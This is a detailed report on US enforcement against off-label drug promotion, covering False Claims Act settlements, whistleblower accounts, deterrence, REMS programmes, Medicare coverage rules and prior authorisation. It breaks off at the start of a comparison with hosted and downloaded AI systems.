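Drug companies have paid billions of dollars to settle claims that they promoted drugs for unapproved uses. Part of the money was criminal fines for misbranding, and much of the rest came through the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue for a share of what the government recovers. The settlements returned money to public insurers, but it is much less clear that they stopped the promotion.

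### How promotion became a false claim

The legal theory connects a sales pitch to a government payment:

1. A sales representative persuades a doctor to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use.
2. A pharmacy fills the prescription for a patient on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and bills the programme.
3. Medicaid pays only for uses that the FDA has approved or that certain expert compendia support. If the use is neither, the pharmacy has claimed money that Medicaid does not owe.
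4. The company caused the false claim, although it never sent a bill.

The company can then owe three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty, according to *Health Law* (2006), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal. If promotion led Medicaid to pay $10 million for uses it did not cover, the damages alone could reach $30 million. The theory doesn't apply to off-label uses that a compendium supports, because Medicaid covers those.

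David Franklin, a microbiologist, was the first to establish this theory in court. Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, hired him in 1996 to talk to doctors about its epilepsy drug Neurontin. He left after four months and sued in August of that year. In *Franklin v. Parke-Davis*, the company argued that its sales talk had not caused the claims because doctors and pharmacists had made their own decisions. Judge Patti Saris rejected this argument in 2001. According to the law firm Mintz, she held that someone else's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is unforeseeable, and the company had allegedly intended doctors and pharmacists to act as they did.

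The company also argued that Franklin had to show it had lied to doctors. In 2003 Saris rejected that argument too, ruling that promotion could create liability if it led Medicaid to pay for uncovered uses, even if the sales representatives had told the truth. The company settled in May 2004, before trial, and Franklin received about $24.6 million.

### What the companies paid

Over the two decades to 2010, drug companies paid more in federal penalties for off-label promotion than for any other offence, according to a report by Almashat and colleagues for the consumer group Public Citizen. The table lists six major resolutions, with amounts in millions of dollars taken from the Department of Justice's announcements. Some settlements also covered kickbacks (payments meant to induce prescriptions), and the department did not always say how much of the money was for each offence.

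| Year | Company and main drugs | Main unapproved uses promoted | Guilty plea | Total | Off-label promotion only | Off-label promotion mixed with other misconduct | Other charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Warner-Lambert: Neurontin | Bipolar disorder, pain, migraine | Two felonies | 430 | 240 | 190 | 0 |
| 2009 | Eli Lilly: Zyprexa | Dementia in older people | One misdemeanour | 1,415 | 1,415 | 0 | 0 |
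| 2009 | Pfizer: Bextra and others | Uses and doses the FDA had refused on safety grounds | One felony | 2,300 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2012 | Abbott: Depakote | Agitation in dementia, schizophrenia | One misdemeanour | 1,500 | 700 | 800 | 0 |
| 2012 | GlaxoSmithKline: Paxil, Wellbutrin and others | Depression in under-18s (Paxil); weight loss and sexual dysfunction (Wellbutrin) | Two misbranding counts, one of failing to report safety data | 3,000 | 757 | 1,043 | 1,200 |
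| 2013 | Johnson & Johnson: Risperdal, Invega, Natrecor | Agitation in dementia (Risperdal); repeated outpatient infusions for heart failure (Natrecor) | Misbranding of Risperdal; a misdemeanour over Natrecor in 2011 | 2,209 | 669 | 1,391 | 149 |

The six totals add up to about $10.9 billion. About $5.1 billion was for off-label promotion alone, $4.4 billion was for off-label promotion mixed with kickbacks or other misconduct, and $1.3 billion was for other charges, almost all of it from GlaxoSmithKline. The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* attributes $657 million to misleading statements about the safety of the diabetes drug Avandia, $300 million to false price reports and $243 million to withheld safety data. Counting the whole $3 billion as payment for off-label promotion therefore overstates that payment by at least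 two-thirds.

Three of the six cases involved drugs for nursing-home patients with dementia. Abbott stopped a trial of Depakote in such patients in 1999 because of side effects but continued to promote the drug for them until 2006, according to the Department of Justice's *Abbott Labs to Pay $1.5 Billion to Resolve Criminal & Civil Investigations*. Federal rules restricted the use of antipsychotics in nursing homes. Depakote was not an antipsychotic, so Abbott's sales representatives offered it as a way to avoid the cost and paperwork of complying.

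The pleas also differ in whether they establish intent. Pfizer's subsidiary admitted misbranding Bextra with intent to defraud or mislead. Lilly's misdemeanour required no proof of intent (Ellison, 2009, *Eli Lilly and Co. Agrees to Pay The Largest Ever Criminal Fine*), yet the company paid $615 million in fines and forfeiture. The civil settlements mostly resolved allegations that no court had tested.

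### What the whistleblowers described

Whistleblowers' complaints show how companies promoted unapproved uses while trying to avoid detection. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) analysed 41 complaints from 18 federal cases brought between 1996 and October 2010. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 had been sales representatives, 11 managers, and five were doctors outside the companies.

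Most complaints (35 of 41) alleged that companies had promoted a drug for a disease it was not approved to treat. Others alleged that companies had promoted a drug for a milder form of the approved disease, for a different group of patients, or at an unapproved dose. One company allegedly promoted a skin gel approved for patients over ten as a treatment for babies' nappy rash.

All the complaints described efforts to influence doctors. Thirty-five alleged that companies gave doctors gifts, fees or other money, and 31 alleged that companies presented the evidence selectively or falsely. About half alleged influence over continuing medical education, and about half over journal articles.

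Some companies allegedly also helped doctors get the prescriptions paid for. Eleven complaints alleged that sales staff encouraged false billing codes. One whistleblower described a way around an insurer's rule that patients try a competitor's drug first. The doctor would write prescriptions for both drugs on the same day, and the patient would ignore the competitor's.

In 25 complaints, the companies had taken steps to hide off-label promotion. Company lawyers warned staff against it, but employees often saw the warnings as an excuse the company could use later. One company allegedly labeled documents about unapproved uses "do not detail", meaning that representatives should not use them on sales visits, but designed the labels to peel off easily. Pay also created pressure to promote off-label uses. One company with a drug for a rare condition set sales quotas that its staff could meet only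 by selling the drug for other uses.

Kesselheim and colleagues selected cases that the Department of Justice had joined, so their figures don't show how common these practices were across the industry. Whistleblowers wrote their complaints to win fraud cases, and several complaints about the same company could describe the same conduct. But the complaints help explain why enforcement depended so heavily on insiders. Much of the promotion took place in private conversations between sales representatives and doctors, which regulators could hardly monitor.

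### Whether promotion still paid

The $430 million Neurontin settlement equalled about nine weeks of the drug's US sales, according to The Pink Sheet's *Neurontin Settlement Of $430 Mil. Is High For Off-Label Case* (2004). Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues (2011), in *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use*, estimated the drug's off-label sales at about $2 billion in 2004 alone, nearly five times the settlement. InterMune, a smaller company, paid $37 million in 2006 over its promotion of a rare-disease drug for a lung condition. Sales for the lung condition had reached $141 million in 2003, and trials later showed the drug did not work for it.

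These comparisons overstate the gain from promotion, because doctors would have written some of the prescriptions anyway. In its plea agreement, Warner-Lambert accepted that its crimes had caused $150 million in losses, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004). The settlement was nearly three times that amount, though it looks small against the drug's sales.

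A worked example shows why even triple damages may not deter. Suppose that:

- promotion adds $200 million a year to a drug's sales for five years, or $1 billion in total;
- 80% of the extra sales is profit, so the company gains $800 million;
- public programmes buy a third of the extra prescriptions and cover none of those uses, so triple damages come to $1 billion;
- the company has a 50% chance of having to pay.

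The expected penalty is $500 million, so the company can expect to come out $300 million ahead. The penalty would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 80%.

Delay weakens the penalty further. Franklin's case took almost eight years from complaint to settlement. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, its profits over five years are worth about $607 million at the start. A $1 billion penalty due at the end of the eighth year is worth about $467 million, so the promotion would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. If the company had a 50% chance of paying, the penalty would have to be about $2.6 billion to cancel the gain.

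These figures are invented, and the result would change if promotion produced fewer sales than prosecutors assumed. If a settlement includes damages for every prescription for an uncovered use, even those that doctors would have written without a sales visit, the company pays damages on sales it did not gain from promotion and could easily lose money. The example also leaves out criminal fines, private lawsuits and the risk of exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid. Exclusion could cost a company far more than any fine, but it would also take drugs away from patients who need them, so the threat may not be fully credible.

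Warner-Lambert had another reason to promote the new uses rather than seek approval for them. Neurontin's patent was due to expire soon, and the company was developing a successor. According to the Department of Justice, Warner-Lambert feared that if the FDA approved Neurontin for conditions other than epilepsy, cheap generic copies would compete with the successor for those uses.

### Repeat offenders and compliance agreements

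Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, agreed to a compliance programme as part of the Neurontin settlement in 2004. In 2009 it paid $2.3 billion to settle cases over Bextra and other drugs. In *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*, the prosecutor Mike Loucks said that while Pfizer was negotiating over Neurontin, other parts of the company were breaking the same laws.

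The 2009 settlement also covered alleged off-label promotion of Lyrica (pregabalin), which Pfizer launched in the United States in September 2005, more than a year after it accepted the compliance programme. If the allegations were true, the programme and the $430 million penalty did not prevent the promotion.

Other repeat settlements are weaker evidence, because they often concern conduct from many years earlier. GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2012, but its alleged promotion of Paxil and Wellbutrin had ended by 2003, before the Neurontin settlement could have deterred it. Abbott's case is stronger evidence, because the company admitted promoting Depakote for dementia until 2006. The claims about Johnson & Johnson's antipsychotic Invega covered 2006 to 2009, so the alleged promotion began after the Neurontin settlement.

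Later agreements were meant to change incentives inside companies. Eli Lilly's five-year agreement, described in the Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company Agrees to Pay $1.415 Billion*, required a board committee to certify each year that the compliance programme was effective, and required the company to publish its payments to doctors. Lilly could be excluded from federal health programmes for a serious breach. Abbott's chief executive had to certify that the company was reporting probable violations. GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson had to set up ways to recover bonuses from executives who committed serious misconduct or whose subordinates did.

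The most promising terms concerned the pay of sales staff. The Department of Justice's *Johnson & Johnson to Pay More Than $2.2 Billion* describes how Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had based bonuses on all Risperdal sales in a representative's area, including those from off-label prescriptions. GlaxoSmithKline had to stop basing pay on sales goals for each territory, and Abbott had to stop paying representatives for off-label sales. These terms removed a direct reward for off-label promotion, whereas a certificate from the board might record only that staff had attended training.

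There is little evidence on how well the agreements worked. A fall in reported violations might mean that staff had stopped promoting unapproved uses or had become better at hiding it.

### What happened to prescribing

Researchers have mostly looked for signs of deterrence in prescription data, because prescriptions are easier to count than private sales conversations. Kesselheim and colleagues tracked new gabapentin prescriptions from 1994 to 2005 in Pennsylvania and New Jersey's state programmes for older people on low incomes. They used diagnoses in Medicare records to separate approved from off-label uses.

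Growth in off-label use accelerated after Franklin filed his complaint in August 1996. The researchers had expected it to slow, because the company soon knew that it was under investigation. They expected a further slowdown after January 2000, when the court made the complaint public and doctors could learn of it, but the number of new patients with nerve pain or psychiatric conditions kept rising by about nine per 10,000 people in the programmes every quarter.

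Off-label use of gabapentin began to fall only after the 2004 settlement, and use for epilepsy fell as well. Press coverage may have put doctors and patients off the drug for any purpose. Two competing drugs also won approval for diabetic nerve pain in late 2004. New use fell fastest for psychiatric conditions, where the evidence for gabapentin was weakest, so the settlement may have had some effect. The researchers considered this weak evidence of deterrence. Use of the drug later grew again.

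The study can't show whether Parke-Davis kept promoting the drug during the investigation. If Parke-Davis stopped but doctors kept prescribing the drug off-label out of habit, the prosecution changed the company's conduct too late to affect prescribing.

Two broader studies found larger effects. In an abstract posted by Public Citizen, Gentry reports that False Claims Act settlements led on average to a significant drop in off-label use. Gentry attributes this to lawsuits bringing out information about whether an unapproved use is appropriate. Forlines (2018), in *Essays on the Role of Government Regulation and Policy*, found that prescriptions and spending for drugs prone to off-label use fell by up to 14% under whistleblower laws. Companies may have cut back on sales visits, or doctors may have become more cautious.

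Forlines's result is the better evidence of general deterrence because it concerns the effect of the laws on many drugs rather than the aftermath of a single scandal. But 14% is the top of the range. Enforcement most likely reduced off-label use only modestly, which is consistent with the evidence that much off-label use doesn't depend on promotion.

### Why the large cases stopped

The run of billion-dollar off-label settlements ended with Johnson & Johnson in 2013. Smaller cases continued, and in 2017 Celgene paid $280 million to settle a whistleblower suit over its promotion of cancer drugs, after the government had declined to take over the case. But in 2024 the defence lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law remarked that it had not discussed a False Claims Act case about off-label promotion for some time.

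The number of cases may have fallen in the 2010s because companies behaved better. Settlements often came five to ten years after the conduct, so if companies had become more careful after the first large penalties, cases would have fallen at about that time. Drug companies had also tightened their industry code on gifts, and a 2010 federal law required them to disclose payments to doctors. But a decline in cases can't show that off-label promotion declined, particularly when so many whistleblowers described efforts to hide it.

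Court rulings are another possible cause of the decline. *United States v. Caronia*, the 2012 decision protecting truthful off-label promotion, came shortly before it, but the immediate effect seems to have been small. The Johnson & Johnson settlement came 11 months after the ruling, and the RPM Report's *Risperdal Settlement Shows False Claims Act Prosecutions Still Have Teeth After Caronia* found no apparent sign that prosecutors had changed their approach. The legal scholar Joan Krause likewise observed in *Truth, Falsity, and Fraud* that the ruling had left civil settlements almost unaffected. Many of the large cases involved alleged kickbacks or false statements, which *Caronia* did not protect.

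In 2016, the ruling in *Polansky v. Pfizer* weakened the False Claims Act theory more directly. A whistleblower alleged that Pfizer had promoted the cholesterol drug Lipitor off-label. The appeals court doubted that anyone in the chain from doctor to pharmacist had made a false claim, as Mintz's *The Past, Present, and Future of Government Regulation of Off-Label Communications* (2017) explains. The doctor may prescribe off-label, the patient probably doesn't know whether the use is approved, and the pharmacist can't tell from the prescription. The court added that Congress had not meant the Act to be a "back-door regulatory regime" for enforcing FDA rules.

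A month later, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, the Supreme Court held that a false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay. If Medicaid routinely pays for a use it knows is off-label, a whistleblower will struggle to meet that test. These rulings made new cases harder to win, but they came too late to explain why the large settlements stopped after 2013.

Prosecutors may also have turned to kickbacks because kickback cases are easier to prove. Since 2010, a claim resulting from an illegal kickback has counted as false under federal law. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that the drug's use was unapproved or that the insurer did not cover it, and a company can't easily defend a payment as free speech. The $350 million settlement with the drug company Shire in January 2017 fits this explanation. One whistleblower had alleged that Shire promoted a skin substitute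 for an unapproved kind of leg ulcer, but the settlement papers focused on payments to doctors and mentioned off-label promotion only in passing, according to Skadden's *Recent Settlements Suggest Off-Label Cases* (2017).

A shift towards kickback cases probably explains more of the decline in off-label cases than *Caronia* does. Better conduct may have contributed too, but nobody has measured how much. If prosecutors now use kickback charges against companies that also promote unapproved uses, the number of off-label cases will understate how much of that promotion continues.

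In another kickback case, Dompé, the maker of Oxervate, agreed in September 2026 to pay $32 million, according to Claims Journal's *Drug Maker Paying $32M to Resolve Kickbacks Law Violations in California* (2026). The government alleged that between 2018 and 2021 the company used two charitable foundations to cover Medicare patients' share of the drug's price, which encouraged them to buy it. The reported allegations did not concern unapproved uses.

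One settlement can't show what most federal cases are about. The government has also not abandoned the misbranding law. It has used the law to investigate companies that supply drugs for minors with gender dysphoria. Those investigations followed a presidential order about one treatment, which suggests that a company's risk of prosecution for off-label promotion now depends partly on which use it promotes.

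## Whether controls at the point of use hold

A prosecution usually comes years after the sales visit that led to it. A pharmacist who must refuse to dispense a drug, or an insurer that refuses to pay for it, can act before the patient takes the first dose. US regulators and insurers have tried several such controls, with very different results.

### How a REMS works

Since 2007, the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) if it decides that a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The mildest programmes only require leaflets for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest restrict who can get the drug, usually through three checks:

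- **Prescriber certification.** The doctor studies the risks, enrols in the programme and agrees to its rules. Some programmes also set a test.
- **Patient enrolment.** The doctor explains the risks, the patient signs a form, and the programme adds the patient to a central database.
- **Pharmacy checks.** Wholesalers supply only certified pharmacies, and the pharmacist must confirm that the programme's conditions are met before handing over the drug.

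The drug's manufacturers run the programme and report on it to the FDA, so they have to enforce its rules on their own customers. Whether the control holds also depends heavily on what the pharmacist can confirm, because a laboratory result is harder to get wrong or to fake than a doctor's signature on a form.

### Fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid that can stop the breathing of someone whose body is not used to such drugs. Several companies sold it as fast-acting lozenges, tablets and sprays absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved these products only for sudden pain in cancer patients who were opioid-tolerant, meaning they had taken a substantial daily dose of another opioid for at least a week. From March 2012, a REMS covered the whole class and required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol.

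Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, used a freedom of information request to obtain 4,877 pages of FDA records on the programme's first five years. The training seems to have taught doctors the rule, since after a year 87% of those surveyed knew that patients without opioid tolerance should not take the products. But when the companies analysed insurance claims for their fourth-year report, they found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) were not opioid-tolerant. A year later the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4% by product.

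The records suggest several reasons for the failure, including a change to the statement doctors had to sign. It originally read "My patient is opioid tolerant". After companies and doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, the FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. A doctor could sign the new statement truthfully and still prescribe to a patient who had never taken an opioid.

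The companies were also responsible for finding violations, and could warn, suspend or remove doctors who broke the rules. From the second year on, they reported no prescriptions to non-tolerant patients through their monitoring, and they never reported removing a doctor for inappropriate prescribing. The FDA did not ask for an analysis of insurance claims until August 2015, more than three years after the programme began. It had set no target for the share of patients who should be opioid-tolerant, and its only numerical target was that at least 65% of people surveyed should answer each question correctly. In December 2017, the FDA concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

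Many doctors also prescribed the products for patients without cancer. In the fourth-year survey, 34% said they did so for chronic pain, mostly because the products worked, acted fast or succeeded where other drugs had failed. More training would probably not have changed the minds of doctors who gave those reasons.

The programme had some effect. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, studied prescriptions paid for by Medicare's drug plans between 2010 and 2014. Prescribing of the products fell by 27% when the REMS began, but it started rising again about a year later and soon returned almost to its old level, although fewer doctors were prescribing. The increase coincided with the growth of Subsys, a new fentanyl spray whose manufacturer, Insys, reportedly helped doctors and patients through the programme's requirements.

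Before the REMS, about 30% of first fentanyl prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the programme began and kept falling. These figures are lower than the companies' 51% partly because Fleischman and colleagues used a looser test. They counted patients as tolerant if their average dose had been high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days, while the companies looked only at the days just before the fentanyl prescription. The programme probably reduced the most dangerous prescribing, but a large share of patients still had no known opioid tolerance.

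The REMS did less to restrict the products to people with cancer. Over the five years, 72% of the prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, and the REMS did not significantly change that share. When it began, prescriptions fell by 27% both for patients with cancer and for those without. The paperwork seems to have made doctors less likely to prescribe the products to anyone, including the patients for whom the FDA had approved them.

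Other opioids provide a rough comparison. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* examined 153,385 episodes of treatment with opioids labelled only for tolerant patients, and found no evidence of tolerance in the patient's records in more than half of them. These opioids included extended-release products that patients could get without enrolling in any programme. The written rules for the fentanyl products were much stricter, but the companies' own figures for those products were not clearly better.

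In December 2020 the FDA tightened the programme. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* says that doctors now had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacists had to verify it, for instance by checking the state's prescription database. There was little time to judge the new rules. The FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* reports that the manufacturers stopped making the products in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. The FDA had not asked them to stop, and the remaining patients had to find another treatment. The stricter checks may have contributed to the fall in use, but the prosecution of Insys and doctors' growing caution about opioids may have too.

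### Thalidomide and isotretinoin

REMS programmes for drugs that cause birth defects have done better, at least at controlling who receives the drug. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with a restricted distribution programme that later became a model for others. Patients who could become pregnant had to use two methods of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

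*Thalidomide use in the US* reports that about 124,000 patients had registered with the programme by the end of 2004, of whom about 6,000 could become pregnant. Of the 72 who had a positive pregnancy test, 69 were not pregnant, two had become pregnant before they received the drug, and one had become pregnant while taking it. Insurance claims from later years, which cover thalidomide and two related drugs, show both of the required pregnancy tests before treatment for only a minority of patients who could become pregnant, though some clinics may have run tests without billing for them. The low number of pregnancies may therefore be partly due to the patients' age and illness as well as to the programme.

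The same programme did nothing to keep thalidomide to its approved use. Between July 2001 and the end of 2004, more than 88% of the drug's use was for cancer, which the label did not then cover. The programme kept the drug away from pregnant patients, and doctors used it for whatever disease they thought it would help.

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, also causes severe birth defects, and regulators tightened the controls on it over several decades. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) describes how the manufacturer at first relied on the label and letters to doctors, then added patient education and consent forms in 1988. In 2000 the FDA's advisers heard that 36% of women of childbearing age had not had a pregnancy test before treatment.

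In 2001 the manufacturer asked doctors to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to tell the pharmacist that they had counselled and tested the patient. More than 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9% of the women whose prescriptions had one said they had not been tested. The sticker had the same weakness as the fentanyl form, because the pharmacist had to rely on the doctor's word.

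The current programme, iPLEDGE, replaced the sticker in 2006 with an authorisation number from a central system. For a patient who can become pregnant, the system issues a number only after:

1. the doctor has entered a negative pregnancy test for that month and confirmed that the patient has received counselling;
2. the doctor and the patient have separately entered her contraception, and their answers on the main method match;
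3. the patient has answered questions about the risks.

The pharmacist can then dispense up to 30 days' supply. Between 2017 and 2021, pharmacies dispensed only 0.6 to 2 of every 10,000 prescriptions without an authorisation.

The FDA says about one in 1,000 treated patients who could become pregnant still did, or just over 180 in each reporting period. The usual explanations were that the patient had not used two methods of contraception, had not remained abstinent or had used a method that failed. A few had taken leftover pills. The manufacturers' *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023) says that over 16 years the programme detected at least 516 pregnancies before the patient was exposed to the drug.

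*Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* is less favourable. It reports more than 4,600 pregnancies between 2006 and 2017, an annual rate of 0.3% to 0.5% after the first year, and comparisons suggesting that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce fetal exposure compared with the sticker. Those rates are several times the FDA's, which cover later years and may have been counted differently. Both accounts allow that patients can still become pregnant when a pharmacy follows the rules almost perfectly, because a negative test can't prevent a later pregnancy.

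The checks also delayed treatment. Patients who could become pregnant had seven days from their test to collect the drug, and those who missed the deadline for their first prescription had to wait at least 19 days from that test before taking another. Between 15% and 20% missed that deadline. Over about five years, the tests taken after the extra wait detected 12 pregnancies. In 2011 the chair of an FDA advisory meeting suggested that the programme might have "maximized our ability to control people". In December 2021 the programme moved to a new computer system, and many patients and doctors could not log in, which interrupted treatment.

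In February 2026 the FDA approved looser iPLEDGE rules, to take effect 180 days later. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the new rules remove the 19-day wait and let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun. Home tests are more convenient for patients but easier to falsify.

Like the thalidomide programme, iPLEDGE does not restrict the drug to its approved use. The label covers only severe acne that has not responded to other treatment, but iPLEDGE does not require a particular diagnosis for authorisation. A doctor can prescribe isotretinoin for moderate acne or an inherited skin disease, and the pharmacist will receive an authorisation number if iPLEDGE's conditions are met.

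### Growth hormone

Congress set stricter limits on human growth hormone, a drug mainly for children who do not grow normally. In 1990 it made distributing the hormone for unauthorised uses a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten if the recipient is under 18. Cronin recounts in *Bureaucrats vs. Physicians* that the FDA reads the permitted uses narrowly, and that doctors who offer the hormone to counter ageing dispute that reading.

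The trade in growth hormone continued. In 2005, *Provision or Distribution of Growth Hormone for "Antiaging"* (Perls, Reisman and Olshansky) described distribution and use against ageing as common. One of its indicators was a web search that returned 3.4 million results, which is better evidence of marketing than of how many people took the drug. In a statement on growth hormone, Agent Davis attributed a significant rise in unlawful distribution to low black-market prices, easy access and a mistaken belief that the drug was fairly safe.

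The best estimate of how much human growth hormone is sold to people who cannot legally receive it comes from an Associated Press investigation, *Big Pharma cashes in on HGH abuse* (Caruso and Donn, 2013). The reporters found that many users switched to approved brands after the government began a crackdown on illegal imports in 2006. Inflation-adjusted sales rose by 69% between 2005 and 2011, compared with 12% for the average prescription drug. Specialists estimated that fewer than 45,000 Americans had a condition that justified the hormone. If each had collected a three-month supply four times a year, pharmacies would have filled about 180,000 orders, but they filled 340,000. The reporters concluded that at least half of one year's sales probably went to people who could not legally receive the drug.

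That conclusion depends heavily on the size of each order. If patients collected one month's supply at a time, 45,000 of them would have accounted for 540,000 orders, and there would be no excess. But other evidence makes substantial illegal use likely. Doctors said that more than 90% of legitimate patients were children, yet 40% of the side-effect reports over a year concerned adults, whose average age was 53. The pharmacy figures also leave out what clinics sold directly to patients.

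The law may have deterred many doctors, though nobody can say how much use there would have been without it. But doctors who ignored it ran little risk. A doctor could record a hormone deficiency as the diagnosis, and the pharmacist had no easy way to check. Patients paid $6,000 to $12,000 a year, so the doctor, the pharmacy and the manufacturer all gained from the sale, and the patient had no reason to complain.

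### What Medicare will pay for

Medicare's drug plans follow much the same rule as Medicaid. They may pay for a drug only when it is used for a "medically accepted indication", meaning a use that the FDA has approved or a recognised compendium supports. For most drugs, the plans consult two compendia, AHFS Drug Information and DRUGDEX. CMS, which runs Medicare, has also recognised others for cancer drugs, including one from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres.

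The compendia grade the evidence, and the grade can decide whether Medicare pays. *Determination of Approved and Accepted Off-label Drug Indications* sets out how Noridian, a Medicare contractor, applies the rule to drugs that doctors give in clinics. Noridian accepts a cancer use that the network's compendium places in category 1 or 2A. For a use in category 2B, it expects the doctor to supply published trials. If any of the compendia lists a use as unsupported or not recommended, Noridian will not pay.

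The rule excludes many treatments that specialists accept. Derm.city's *Reimbursement procedure for off-label medications may be unreliable* reports that the dermatologist John Barbieri and colleagues listed 238 accepted treatments for 22 chronic skin diseases and found only 73 of them (31%) in either of the two main compendia. According to the Center for Biosimilars, the researchers objected that doctors could not check in advance whether a drug plan would pay and had no way to appeal. Some of the literature cited in the compendia predated the 1980s.

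Medicare has also paid for uses that the rule seems to exclude. Its drug plans had paid for all the fentanyl prescriptions that Fleischman and colleagues studied. The products were approved only for cancer pain, so if 72% of the prescriptions went to patients without cancer, Medicare paid for roughly 70,000 prescriptions outside the approved use in five years. In 2010 the plans also allowed 22,169 growth hormone prescriptions, 78% more than five years earlier, according to Caruso and Donn. Some of those patients may have had an approved condition, but a plan can't apply the rule unless it asks for the diagnosis.

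### Prior authorisation and GLP-1 drugs

Insurers can get the missing information through prior authorisation. The doctor sends the diagnosis, often with test results or a record of earlier treatment, and the insurer decides whether to pay before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. The check depends on the doctor's office sending accurate information. Whistleblowers had already accused sales staff at other companies of encouraging false billing codes. Insys went further and set up a unit that misled insurers about patients' diagnoses to get them to pay for Subsys. In 2019 a federal jury convicted its founder, John Kapoor, and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy.

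GLP-1 drugs are a current test of this kind of control. They imitate a gut hormone that helps regulate blood sugar and appetite. Novo Nordisk sells one of them, semaglutide, as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. Many insurers cover Ozempic but not Wegovy, so people who want to lose weight have a reason to ask for Ozempic. Insurers often respond by requiring evidence of diabetes, such as a blood test or earlier prescriptions for diabetes drugs, which is much easier to verify than a report of pain.

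Insurers limit coverage mainly to control costs, and their limits do not always follow the label. A 2003 law kept Medicare's drug plans from covering drugs for weight loss, even after the FDA approved Wegovy for that purpose. In November 2025 the government announced that Medicare would start covering GLP-1 drugs for some patients with obesity.

An insurer's refusal to pay also doesn't stop patients from getting Ozempic for weight loss, since doctors can still prescribe it to those who pay for it themselves. While semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, was in short supply from 2022 to early 2025, US law let pharmacies make their own versions, and online clinics sold these widely for weight loss. The FDA had not reviewed them for safety, effectiveness or quality. Some patients whose insurers refused to pay for an approved product may have bought an unapproved one instead. None of these purchases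 appears in insurers' claims, so an insurer could record almost no off-label use even if many of its members were buying the drug themselves.

### Which controls had low leakage

The table compares the controls on who checks, what they can see, who gains from a breach and what else the patient can get.

| Control | Who checks | Whether the use is visible | Who gains from a breach | Substitutes | Leakage |
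|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl REMS, before 2020 | Manufacturers and pharmacists, relying on the doctor's form | Hardly, until the companies analysed claims | Manufacturer, and patients who want relief | Other opioids | High |
| Thalidomide and isotretinoin programmes: pregnancy | Doctor and pharmacist, before each supply | Yes, through a test | Manufacturer gains a sale, but the patient risks serious harm to a child | Other treatments; leftover pills | Low |
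| The same programmes: approved disease | Nobody | No | Manufacturer, and often the patient | Other treatments | Very high for thalidomide; unmeasured for isotretinoin |
| Growth hormone law | Police and prosecutors, after the sale | Rarely | Clinic, pharmacy, manufacturer and, in their own view, patients | Black-market supplies | Probably high |
| Medicare's payment rule | Drug plan | Only if the plan asks for a diagnosis | Patient and manufacturer | Paying privately; other covered drugs | High for fentanyl |
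| Prior authorisation for GLP-1 drugs | Insurer, before it pays | Yes, if records are honest | Patient and manufacturer | Paying privately; pharmacy-made versions | Unmeasured, and partly outside the insurer's view |

Leakage was lowest where someone had to check a specific, testable fact before every supply and the patient also had a strong reason to stay within the limit. It was high where the control depended on a signature or a diagnosis that nobody verified. The cases are few and differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much each feature contributed. The isotretinoin programmes are the closest to a controlled comparison, because the pharmacy check changed while the drug and the danger stayed the same. Even there, better control over dispensing did not clearly reduce the number of pregnancies.

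Whether a control holds seems to depend as much on who gains from the use as on who does the checking. The fentanyl manufacturers could remove doctors from the programme, but each removal would have reduced their sales. Insurers save money when they refuse to pay for a use. That makes them stricter, but it also gives them a reason to refuse uses that are well supported, as dermatologists have found with Medicare.

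Patients have less reason to get around a limit on a drug if another treatment is nearly as good. But if they can get the same drug from a source the limit doesn't cover, the limit mostly changes where they buy it, as happened with growth hormone and semaglutide.

None of these controls clearly kept a drug to its approved indication at the pharmacy counter. The ones that worked best enforced a simpler condition, such as that the patient was not pregnant, which a test can show. A doctor has to judge whether acne is severe enough for isotretinoin, and that doctor is the one who wants to prescribe it.

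## Whether AI systems can be held to their approved uses better than drugs

The most effective drug controls required someone to check a testable fact each time before the drug was supplied. A company that hosts an AI system can run a check before every answer, but a developer can't do this for a model that people have downloaded. The table compares hosted and downloaded AI systems with an ordinary prescription drug on the features that seemed to affect use outside the approved purposes.

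| Feature | Prescription drug | Hosted AI system | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use | The doctor; the pharmacist rarely sees the diagnosis | The provider can see each request, but not what the user does with the answer | Whoever runs the copy |
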